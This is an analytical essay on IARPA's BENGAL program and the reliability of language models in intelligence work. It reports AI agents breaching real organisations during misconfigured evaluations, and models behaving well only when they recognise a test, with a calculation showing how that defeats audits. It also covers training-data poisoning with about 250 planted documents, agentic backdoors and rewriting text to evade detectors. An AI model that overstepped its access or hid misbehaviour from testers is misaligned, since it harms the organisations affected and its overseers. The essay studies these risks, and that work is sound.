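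Propagandists make claims from a few sources look like many independent reports. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by the news-rating company NewsGuard, describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that pose as local and national news outlets in dozens of languages. NewsGuard found that the network writes nothing original and republishes material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated its output at 3.6 million articles a year. If a tool treated 150 of the network's reports of a claim as independent, and each as only 1.1 times likelier to appear if the claim were true than if it were false, the reports together would turn even odds into odds of about 1.6 million to 1 that the claim was true.

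Comparing texts catches crude copying but misses copies that have been translated or automatically rewritten. Shared mistakes are a better clue, because five reporters who each interviewed a witness are unlikely to misspell a colonel's name in the same way. A tool can also mistake independent reports for copies. Five honest reporters at one press conference will all quote the same sentence, and their reports are good evidence that the minister said it, though poor evidence that he told the truth.

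Copied claims can also gain credibility by appearing in more trusted sources. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors steadily cited Pravda sites. A model that processes one of those articles gets the claim from Wikipedia, one step further removed from Moscow.

### Poisoned training data

Developers take much of a model's training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

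Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each model's training text to create a hidden trigger, of the kind TrojAI looked for, that would make the model write gibberish.

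The researchers measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e^L, where L is the loss that ordinary training lowers. A perplexity of 20 means the text is about as hard to predict as a series of choices among 20 equally likely tokens. They compared the models' output on 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

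Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a mix of clean and planted examples, so that it would comply with harmful requests when it saw a trigger. The attack's success depended on the number of planted examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a trigger.

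The number stays constant perhaps partly because larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out. Another reason is probably that a trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training text, so no clean document contradicts the planted ones. A false story about a major battle would compete with thousands of accurate reports, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 articles could change a model's account of a war, though they might have more effect on its account of a village that nobody else has written about.

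The study is also limited by the size of its models. Thirteen billion parameters is small for a current commercial model, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more harmful than gibberish. The researchers also did not test whether the triggers would survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic argues that attackers were limited less by the number of documents they could write than by the difficulty of getting any into a developer's dataset.

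*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) traces planted content from web pages into crawled collections, through developers' filtering, and into a trained model's answers. It covers the web at large, whereas earlier researchers had concentrated on Wikipedia, which supplies only 0.067% of the documents in a modern training collection. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites follow-up research which found that planted text can get into realistic web-crawl collections. This finding weakens Anthropic's reassurance, but it does not show that planted text gets through a commercial developer's private filters.

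According to the same review, Souly and colleagues showed that poisoning survives fine-tuning, but they write that they did not assess this. An earlier experiment they cite did find that it survived, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* examines a more dangerous case, in which planted web text leads an AI agent to take a harmful action even after all its later training. This would be a greater threat to an agency than gibberish, which an analyst notices at once.

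A government can also influence a model without an attack of this kind, by controlling its country's press. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, reports six studies. The researchers looked for Chinese state media in open training collections, ran training experiments, and then audited commercial models. Across countries, models were more favourable to governments when prompted in the languages of places with less media freedom. The researchers acknowledge that this last result is a correlation, and they rely on the Chinese case to establish how the influence works. An analyst who asks about a government in its own language, hoping to draw on local sources, may therefore get an answer closer to the official line.

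Developers can filter such material out before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed Russian-language text on certain topics and whole websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They believe that nobody had done this before. NewsGuard doubts that blocking domains can work for long, because the network keeps adding new ones and the same claims remain on the sites it copies from. Filtering also has a drawback for intelligence work, because an analyst of Russian policy needs a model that knows what Moscow is claiming. Labeling the text with its source would be more useful than deleting it, if a model could keep the labels through training.

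### Propaganda in the pages a chatbot reads

The TildeOpen developers justified their filter partly with a NewsGuard finding that chatbots repeat the Pravda network's claims about a third of the time. Other researchers dispute what this figure means. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, presenting each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), published seven months later, reports a test with a much lower figure. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes a newer test, which the US radio network ran with NewsGuard on false claims from Russia, China and Iran.

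| | NewsGuard, published March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 | 180 |
| Main result | 34% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it, 18% did neither | 5% supported the false claim | About three-quarters debunked it |

Differences in method explain part of the gap. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution. Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard confused repeating a claim with flagging it, used obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and did not publish all its prompts. NewsGuard defends the hostile prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* on the grounds that real users have agendas and some want to produce propaganda. That is a fair reason to test a public chatbot, but it matters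 less for an analyst, who may ask a question with a false assumption but has no reason to request a fake story. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for the three kinds of prompt, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate an analyst would encounter.

NewsGuard's figures also can't show that the network caused the false answers. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers of any kind linked to Pravda articles, so at least 95 of the false answers didn't link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots never cite sources and could account for most of those, but the claims also circulated on the state media that the network copies.

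Alyukov and colleagues studied why chatbots cite the Pravda network. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Only 34 of the 416 answers cited Pravda sites, almost all of them from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 used the sites to support a false claim. Every citation came in reply to a narrow question about details that the mainstream press had not covered, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite the sites because of a "data void", a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing, and not because Moscow has successfully "groomed" the models. They reason that grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question.

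This inference is less certain than the numbers behind it, because a network that deliberately filled gaps in coverage would also be cited mainly on obscure subjects. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, notes earlier research suggesting that hostile states may be targeting data voids on purpose. The national security publication Lawfare describes how a false story that has saturated fringe outlets exploits such a void. Alyukov and colleagues themselves allow that someone may create a void artificially. The citations can depend on both the gap and the propaganda.

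Calling this "grooming" also conflates poisoned training data with poisoned search results. The chatbots in these tests could search the web, and NewsGuard quotes one that cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025, two weeks before the audit came out. The chatbot must have read the article when it answered, since a developer could hardly have trained a model on it and released that model in two weeks. The audits therefore provide evidence about poisoned search results but very little about poisoned training data. A researcher could separate the two by putting the same questions to a model with search turned off.

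NPR's test dropped the hostile prompts and kept the neutral and leading ones. The chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims. Google objected that the questions were rare and unrepresentative. The answers also differed in where they placed a warning. Meta AI attributed a fabricated story to the French magazine *Le Point* and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, so an official who read just the opening lines, as many do, would have learned the false version.

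The data void matters more for an intelligence agency than for the public. NPR cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. IARPA's draft mentions situations "where only sparse information is available", and an analyst who follows a garrison town or a minor militia works in those conditions every day. The averages in the table include subjects that fact-checkers had already covered, so they may understate an analyst's risk. A BENGAL tool could help by counting the independent origins behind an answer and telling the analyst when there is only one, without having to decide who is lying.

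### A detector built on readable features

In October 2026, researchers from the University of Pennsylvania and Google DeepMind published *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, funded by BENGAL and DARPA's SciFy program. The paper does not say which BENGAL topic it serves, and its examples of use are student essays, peer review, job applications and online moderation. Poisoned sources are the closest fit, because NewsGuard says that many of the Pravda network's articles are AI-generated and because IARPA asked for explainable ways of judging sources, but this is an inference. Detecting AI-generated text would not by itself show whether a source is reliable, since machine-written text can be accurate and people also write propaganda.

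The most accurate detectors are neural networks that classify text without giving reasons. The researchers set out to turn one into a detector that gives readable reasons. They first fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to tell human text from machine text, using 610,000 documents that included the output of 41 language models.

They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates the first one's internal computations into separate features. In the list of numbers, x, that a layer produces for each token, any one number may reflect several unrelated things. The autoencoder converts x into a much longer list, f, and then tries to rebuild x from it. Training minimises

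‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|,

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the strength of the second term. The first term keeps the translation accurate. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, so that only a few features are active at a time and each tends to correspond to one recognisable thing.

Next, another language model read passages where a feature was active and described the feature in at most 20 words. To check the description, the researchers had the model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents, and kept only features whose predicted and actual rankings correlated above 0.7. They then trained a simple classifier that multiplies each remaining feature by a weight and adds up the results. An auditor can list the features that contributed most to any verdict.

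In a collection of peer reviews, for instance, the feature "the word 'thorough'" was active in about 80,000 machine-written texts and fewer than 10,000 human ones. "Seem" or "seems", used to express an opinion, was more common in the human texts.

The researchers tested three versions. One converts the fine-tuned detector as described. The other two read features from Gemma as Google released it, one with ready-made autoencoders and the other with autoencoders trained further on the detection data. The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts each detector caught when allowed to misclassify 5% of human texts. The familiar texts come from the same mixture as the training data. COLING and RAID are public test collections of unfamiliar texts.

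| Detector | Familiar text | COLING test | RAID test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma, no readable features | 98.9 | 53.2 | 74.9 |
| Converted detector | 96.7 | 49.1 | 64.5 |
| Unaltered Gemma, ready-made autoencoders | 75.5 | 61.3 | 78.6 |
| Unaltered Gemma, further-trained autoencoders | 81.4 | 89.2 | 84.4 |
| Classifier on grammar and punctuation | 36.2 | 33.6 | 43.6 |

Conversion lowers performance by about two points on familiar text, a small loss in exchange for readable reasons. On unfamiliar text, the converted detector keeps the original's weaknesses and performs somewhat worse. The better results on unfamiliar text come from the versions that use Gemma without fine-tuning, so the paper's claim of stronger performance there doesn't apply to the conversion method. Fine-tuning probably made the model rely on patterns in the training collection that other texts lack. An agency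 would mostly encounter unfamiliar text, since new language models appear every few weeks.

Even the best of these versions would produce many false alarms in routine use. If 500 of 10,000 news articles are machine-written, a detector that catches 89.2% of them finds 446 but also flags 475 of the 9,500 human-written articles, so more than half of the flagged articles would be human-written. The readable reasons therefore matter, because an analyst who sees that a verdict depends mainly on punctuation can discount it.

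The reasons can also be misleading. In an informal check of some feature descriptions, the researchers found that roughly half were almost exactly right, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees. For example, a feature may respond to a word only in one setting, but its description may mention the word without the setting.

Readable features also help anyone trying to avoid detection. When the researchers asked a language model only to make machine-written texts sound more human, at most 8.7% of the verdicts changed to "human". When they gave it the list of features behind each verdict and repeated the rewriting three times, between 60% and 100% changed. They take this as evidence that the lists are nearly complete. It also gives an agency facing a state-run network a reason to keep its own detector's lists private. The researchers have published their code and trained models.

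## Which failures the intelligence view selects and which it leaves out

IARPA chose BENGAL's topics for one kind of user, an analyst who reads other people's documents and writes assessments for officials. Comparing the topics with a list of risks meant for every kind of organisation shows how that choice shaped the program. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also ran TrojAI's tests, published such a list in July 2024. Its voluntary guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

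### Twelve risks and BENGAL's topics

In the table, "covered" means that a BENGAL topic asks for research on most of what NIST describes, and "partly" means that a topic addresses one aspect of it. The table is based only on the topics because McKinnon told bidders to work on one or more of them.

| NIST's risk | 2023 topics | 2026 topics | What BENGAL takes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Absent | Absent | Nothing |
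| Confabulation, NIST's word for hallucination | Covered | Covered | Ungrounded, incorrect or misleading output |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Absent | Absent | Nothing |
| Data privacy | Partly | Partly | Leaks and inferences, but of state secrets more than private lives |
| Environmental impacts | Absent | Absent | Nothing |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Partly | Absent | In 2023, slants that mislead the reader, and contrasting views |
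| Human-AI configuration (over-reliance, unjustified distrust, emotional attachment) | Partly | Absent | In 2023, finding an analyst's blind spots |
| Information integrity (false or unlabelled content, disinformation) | Partly | Partly | Coping with such content, but not stopping its production |
| Information security | Partly | Partly | Poisoned data and models that draw secrets out of users, but not hacking with AI |
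| Intellectual property | Absent | Absent | Nothing |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Absent | Absent | Nothing |
| Value chain (opaque or unvetted parts from suppliers) | Partly | Partly | The quality of the sources that supply a model's text |

In 2023 IARPA covered one of the twelve risks, partly covered six and left out five. By 2026 it covered one, partly covered four and left out seven. The two additional omissions came from dropping the bias topic, which had also contained IARPA's only request for research on analysts' own blind spots.

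NIST pairs bias with homogenization, the tendency of a model's output to become too uniform, and warns that organisations relying on the same model can all fail at once. If three intelligence agencies each ask the same commercial model for a first draft on whether a government will fall, an official may receive three matching assessments. The official will probably treat them as corroboration, although they share one origin, like the copied news reports in the last section. IARPA's 2023 request for contrasting perspectives was the part of BENGAL that came closest to a remedy.

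The counts are a poor way to grade BENGAL, because NIST's entries differ greatly in size and nobody would expect a program for analysts to study carbon emissions. Some markings are also debatable. For example, IARPA wanted to use unlearning to delete secrets, but a method that reliably does that might also delete instructions for making a weapon, so BENGAL could reduce the first risk in the table without having a topic on it.

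A newer list gives a check on the comparison. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. They describe eight risks in three groups:

- *Malicious use*: AI-generated content in crime, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
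- *Malfunctions*: unreliable output and loss of control
- *Systemic risks*: effects on jobs, and on people's ability to make their own informed choices

BENGAL covers much of what Bengio and colleagues say about unreliable output and touches on manipulation through its work on hostile sources. It has no topic on the other six risks. Bengio and colleagues also leave out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, all of which their 2025 edition included. They say they narrowed their scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left broader social concerns to others, such as a United Nations panel. Their omission of bias therefore does not show that the subject has become less important, and it does not help explain why IARPA left it out.

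The check shows that BENGAL doesn't cover models that escape control, a gap that can't be found by comparing the program with NIST's list. NIST considered only risks for which evidence existed in 2024 and set aside "speculative risks" of more advanced systems, so none of its twelve entries covers this one.

### What the analyst's view adds

Most of NIST's entries describe something a model should do less, though NIST counts people's unjustified aversion to AI as a risk alongside their over-reliance on it. IARPA's hallucination topic covers both inventing too much and inferring too little, and its secrecy topic covers both disclosing too much and sharing too little. A chatbot company can lower its hallucination rate by making the model refuse more questions, but a BENGAL team that did so would fail at the part of its task that requires inference.

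IARPA also makes attribution a condition of use. It wrote in its October 2023 draft that applications "must" preserve attribution, whereas NIST only describes trustworthy information as distinguishing fact from inference and linking back to the original source. Suppose a model correctly reports that the railway bridge at Selin closed on Tuesday but gives no source. This isn't a failure under NIST's entry on confabulation, but an analyst can't use the sentence. It could come from a satellite image or a rumour, and without knowing which, the analyst can't write the endnote or the classification marking. Yet IARPA set no topic on attribution itself in 2023 or 2026, so any progress will have to come from teams working on grounding or on the quality of sources.

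NIST warns that a model can infer private facts about a person by "stitching together information from disparate sources". IARPA also considered the case in which a user pieces together a state secret by asking the model one question at a time.

Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers out of a model by breaking a request into smaller steps. A company that runs a public chatbot therefore also needs what IARPA asked for, a way to tell when a series of harmless questions adds up to something dangerous. It would have even more trouble with false alarms than an agency, because people with bad intentions are probably rarer among hundreds of millions of customers than the earlier example assumed for an agency's staff. A tool that tracks what the answers have revealed would work better for both than one that tries to infer users' motives.

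NIST treats data poisoning as a security problem, and the usual remedy is to keep bad material out, but analysts often have to read it. An IARPA director told Defense Daily that the agencies used to have a good idea of how far they could trust their sources, and now face "an almost endless collection" of open ones. IARPA therefore asked for ways to extract sound information from hostile sources, which a security team would probably block.

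### Misuse and built-in behaviour

In the introduction to its 2023 draft, IARPA raised two dangers that none of the draft's topics covered. One was the "hazardous use" of language models by "nefarious actors", and the other was that a model's designers might deliberately build a threat into it. IARPA also listed "Language Model Spearfishing" among the skills for bidders, but no topic required it. On its current page, IARPA still expresses interest in misuse but no longer mentions designers.

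One possible explanation is that IARPA, according to the draft, wanted topics "not addressed by emerging or ongoing Government programs". In late 2023, TrojAI was still studying planted triggers and NIST was setting up an institute to test AI models for safety. IARPA has not given this as its reason. If it was, it no longer applies to planted triggers, because TrojAI was due to finish in mid-2025, before BENGAL's research began.

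Misuse of chatbots remains a problem. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported in November that investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the companies' safeguards. An intelligence agency could reasonably leave fixing public chatbots to their makers, but analysts also have to recognise when adversaries use these tools. IARPA funds work on that only indirectly, through projects such as the University of Pennsylvania's detector of machine-written text.

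Built-in behaviour poses a particular problem for the "virus scan" that IARPA wanted. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Suppose a model tries to draw out secrets in 1% of the real conversations where it has the chance. A tester who sends 1,000 realistic prompts should see about ten attempts, and the chance of seeing none is

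0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about 1 in 23,000. If the model recognises 90% of the prompts as tests and behaves well on those, the rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of seeing nothing is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

More than a third of such scans would find no problem with the model. Sending more prompts would help, but making them harder to distinguish from an analyst's real questions would help more. BENGAL's teams have no access to real questions.

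BENGAL comes closest to this problem in its request for ways to judge, from a model's replies, whether the model is trying to get secrets from the user. Such a tool could run during ordinary work, when there is no test for the model to recognise.

### The people an assessment is about

In 2023 IARPA defined bias by its effect on the reader, and its other topics share this point of view. Each covers possible harm to the analyst or the government, but not to the people the analyst writes about.

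Suppose a model confuses two men with the same name and writes in a summary that a schoolteacher met an arms dealer. A BENGAL team measuring hallucination would count this as one unsupported claim, the same as a wrong date, though it could lead to the teacher being refused a visa, put under surveillance or worse. An error rate that weights every claim equally can therefore favor the wrong tool. A tool that misses 15 errors, five of which accuse the wrong person, scores better than one that misses 20 errors, all of them about dates and places.

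NIST does include this kind of harm, warning under privacy that a model's inferences about a person can do damage even when they are wrong, and that they can contribute to adverse decisions. IARPA's leaders were aware of the stakes too. Hansen reported that in the talk announcing BENGAL's selections, Muller asked how anyone could trust AI when human life is on the line.

McKinnon's rules on ethics approval and on removing names from datasets protect people during the research, but not those whom an agency later studies with the finished tool. Removing names from test documents also makes it hard for a team to measure how often its tool confuses two real people. The team could test with invented people instead, if it gives some of them the same name.

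Some of BENGAL's own tools could also do harm. In the earlier example of a system that watches for suspicious combinations of questions, security officers had to investigate about 600 people for each real seeker they found. A metric that counts only the secrets protected would not include the effect on those 600 people.

More accurate models would lead to fewer false accusations, which is probably the program's best contribution to the safety of the people analysts study. But accuracy doesn't help someone harmed by a correct conclusion, such as a dissident whose hiding place a model infers from harmless posts. Only rules on what agencies may do with such a tool can protect that person, and IARPA left those decisions to the agencies.

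### Analysts who stop checking

People tend to accept an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, which is called automation bias. NIST lists it under human-AI configuration and notes that it can make confabulation and bias more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

A tool that catches hallucinations may also lead analysts to check fewer claims themselves. Suppose a model's summaries contain 1,000 claims, 40 of them invented, and an analyst always spots an invention when checking a claim against the sources. If the analyst checks 80% of the claims, 8 inventions get through. The agency then installs a tool that flags 30 of the 40. Impressed by the tool, the analyst checks only 10% of the claims it passes, and 9 of the remaining 10 inventions get through, one more than before.

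In general the tool helps only if

(1 − c)(1 − v₂) < 1 − v₁,

where c is the share of inventions the tool catches, v₁ is the share of claims the analyst checked before, and v₂ is the share of unflagged claims the analyst still checks afterwards. With c = 0.75 and v₁ = 0.8, v₂ has to be above 20%. An analyst who used to check only half the claims would gain from the tool even after giving up checking altogether. The same software can therefore help hurried analysts and harm careful ones, and a test of the software alone reveals neither effect.

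IARPA's test plan measures the software alone, whereas the Pentagon's Mystic Depot benchmarks are also meant to test people and models working together. A BENGAL team could add such a trial without breaking IARPA's rules. McKinnon called cross-disciplinary teams a plus, and the requirement for ethics approval implies that he expected some research on people. The team would need a few dozen former analysts and some invented reports, and would have to record how much the analysts check as well as what they conclude.

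### Models that act on their own

BENGAL's topics all concern failures in text, where a model writes something false, reveals something secret or repeats something planted. IARPA's 2023 draft described "conversational capabilities" and gave quickly summarising information as an example of their use. An AI agent can also run programs, open files and send messages, often taking many steps before a person looks at the result. Bengio and colleagues judge that agents carry heightened risks because people have fewer chances to intervene before a failure causes harm.

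Agents also make BENGAL's existing problems more serious. A planted document can mislead a model that summarises it, but an agent may also follow instructions in it. NIST reports that researchers have used such prompt injection to steal proprietary data and run malicious code on other people's machines. A source may be dangerous even if every fact in it is true, and BENGAL's work on judging source reliability would miss that danger.

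Two sets of incidents in 2026 went further, because no outsider had planted anything. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had configured wrongly.

The agents in these cases pursued a goal by a route that their operators had not authorised, and none of BENGAL's topics describes that failure. The agents' output was not a hallucination, nobody was trying to extract a secret and no source had been poisoned. For an intelligence agency, the obvious worry is access control. Keeping secrets out of a model's parameters and letting it retrieve only what the current user may read works if the model has no other way to reach the files, but an agent with enough skill and a reason to finish its task might find one.

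The incidents are limited evidence about an analyst's assistant. They happened in tests that asked models to hack, whereas an agent that summarises cables has no such instruction and should not have the tools. They also fall short of what Bengio and colleagues mean by loss of control, in which nobody has a clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities for this, but they rely on evidence published before December 2025, and the 2026 incidents make that judgment less certain.

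IARPA had good reason to leave agents out in 2023, when they could do little. But in November 2024, according to Hansen, IARPA's Muller predicted that "spy-versus-spy interactions" would give way to "AI-versus-AI", in which nobody types the commands for an intrusion. By then IARPA had chosen BENGAL's performers, and rewriting five projects would have delayed the program further. Smith reported that IARPA's newer COSMIC program calls for an agentic system that answers intelligence questions, so the agency is now paying for agents without having set a BENGAL topic on how they fail.

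### Whether security agencies should pay for this research

US security agencies now fund a good deal of university research on the reliability of AI, and BENGAL is part of this pattern. DARPA gave $1.8 million to a team from the University of Maryland and New York University to develop benchmarks of language models' robustness and accuracy, according to Maryland's *UMD Researchers Part of Team Receiving $1.8M DARPA Award*. The research-grants website Granted describes a planned forum called AI Forge, through which DARPA and the National Science Foundation, in partnership with a NIST centre, would "fund, guide, and manage" university projects.

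Muller justified such spending by arguing that companies would neglect questions that matter to intelligence. McKinnon gave a second reason, telling IARPA's readers in 2023 that without ways to adopt the technology safely, the agencies would miss chances to become much more effective.

Critics find that second reason troubling because it makes safety a means of adoption. *Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaif, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that the debate on dangerous AI had focused on hypothetical weapons of mass destruction and neglected uses already under way in intelligence, surveillance and targeting, where mistakes can kill civilians. The paper is not about BENGAL, and its criticism of the focus on weapons of mass destruction does not apply to the program, since IARPA set no topic on them and chose to study the failures of models in intelligence work. Its concern about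 civilians does apply, because IARPA studies those failures as problems for the analyst and has no topic on civilians.

Historians of physics had a similar argument a generation ago. In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Paul Forman claimed that military money after 1940 had turned American physics toward the techniques and devices the armed services wanted, while physicists still believed they were following their own interests. Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold War and Hot Physics* (1990) that this assumes physics would otherwise have taken some proper course, and that nobody can say what it was. Both arguments are relevant to BENGAL, and three features of the program allow a partial test.

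BENGAL's ban on classified data supports the program's defenders, because other scientists can check the methods. Knowledge of the tools will still be lopsided, since the public will probably learn only how they perform on invented secrets.

Only one paper is so far known to acknowledge BENGAL. It is public, deals with detecting machine-written text, and gives only civilian examples of use, so it gives little sign that the agency's mission has narrowed the research. Heng Ji similarly told Adams that CEDAR's work applies to government and the public sector, and gave policy analysis as an example. One paper and one interview are a small sample, and the teams whose topics are unknown may be doing work with fewer civilian uses.

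The critics' best evidence is that IARPA receives prototypes, which are installable software with a user interface. Some of what it asked for could serve surveillance directly. In the 2023 draft, IARPA asked for tools to rate the reliability of "individual content producers from around the world" and for explainable, automated ways to infer a source's intentions. An analyst could use these to discount a propaganda account. An agency could also use them to keep a file on every blogger in a country, rating their honesty and guessing at their motives. IARPA's accelerator programs would add to such a file, since LocUS is meant to work out where someone filmed a video and DECIPHER to interpret coded language. Nothing published connects these programs with BENGAL, but agencies receive the results of all of them.

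Defenders can reply that the agencies are adopting language models anyway, as the CIA's plans show, so a boycott by researchers would leave the same surveillance in place with more mistakes in it. Critics can reasonably answer that if agencies adopt the models whatever the research finds, the research doesn't restrain them, and its main effect may be to reassure. It therefore matters whether a bad result could stop a deployment, and IARPA has not said when one would. Los Alamos can reject a team's score, but it has no announced role in deciding which models the agencies use. BENGAL would be easier to defend if ODNI committed in advance to an error rate above which analysts may not use a summarising tool.

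Five teams are too few to narrow AI safety research by themselves. Narrowing becomes more of a concern if other sponsors choose topics in the same way, and the DARPA award also focuses on robustness and accuracy rather than harm to the people a system judges. A body like AI Forge might choose more broadly because the National Science Foundation has no intelligence mission, but the word "manage" in AI Forge's stated purpose suggests that researchers would have less freedom than under an ordinary grant.

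### Whether the teams would have done it anyway

The performers' earlier papers offer some evidence on Forman's claim. Kathleen McKeown, who leads CEDAR, was working on its central problem before BENGAL existed. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2022), Ladhak, Durmus, McKeown and colleagues pointed out that a summarising program can make fewer factual errors simply by copying more of its source. They therefore compared systems only at the same level of copying, and found that recent methods for improving accuracy did not consistently beat a simple control. IARPA made much the same point a year later when it complained that grounding a model in quotations is too restrictive.

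The other known projects also continue earlier work. In 2024, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and elsewhere published RAID, a large benchmark for detectors of machine-written text, which the BENGAL-funded paper used as one of its two tests on unfamiliar text. Most of the work on how models defer to human speakers probably predates BENGAL too.

So IARPA seems to have found people who already cared about its questions. For Columbia and Pennsylvania, this counts against the idea that the money diverted them. It doesn't refute Forman, because the physicists he studied also felt they were choosing freely. A sponsor can change a field without changing anyone's mind if it funds researchers who share its interests and leaves the others to look for money elsewhere. The proposals IARPA turned down, particularly any on bias, would be better evidence than the ones it accepted, but they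 are not public.

IARPA's funding has more plausibly changed how the research is done. University groups seldom package their software to run on other people's machines, set numerical targets in advance or let a national laboratory rerun their evaluations. If BENGAL's teams do all three, their results will be easier to trust than most in this field.

Secrecy is probably the area where BENGAL is most likely to fund research that would not otherwise exist, because companies have little reason to hide a fact from one cleared user and show it to another. Even this is uncertain, since Rollings and Oard were already studying how released documents combine to reveal protected facts, and public chatbots face a version of the same problem. Three of the five prime performers, Carnegie Mellon, the University of Southern California and IBM, have not announced what they are doing for BENGAL, so nobody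 outside the program can yet compare their funded work with earlier research.
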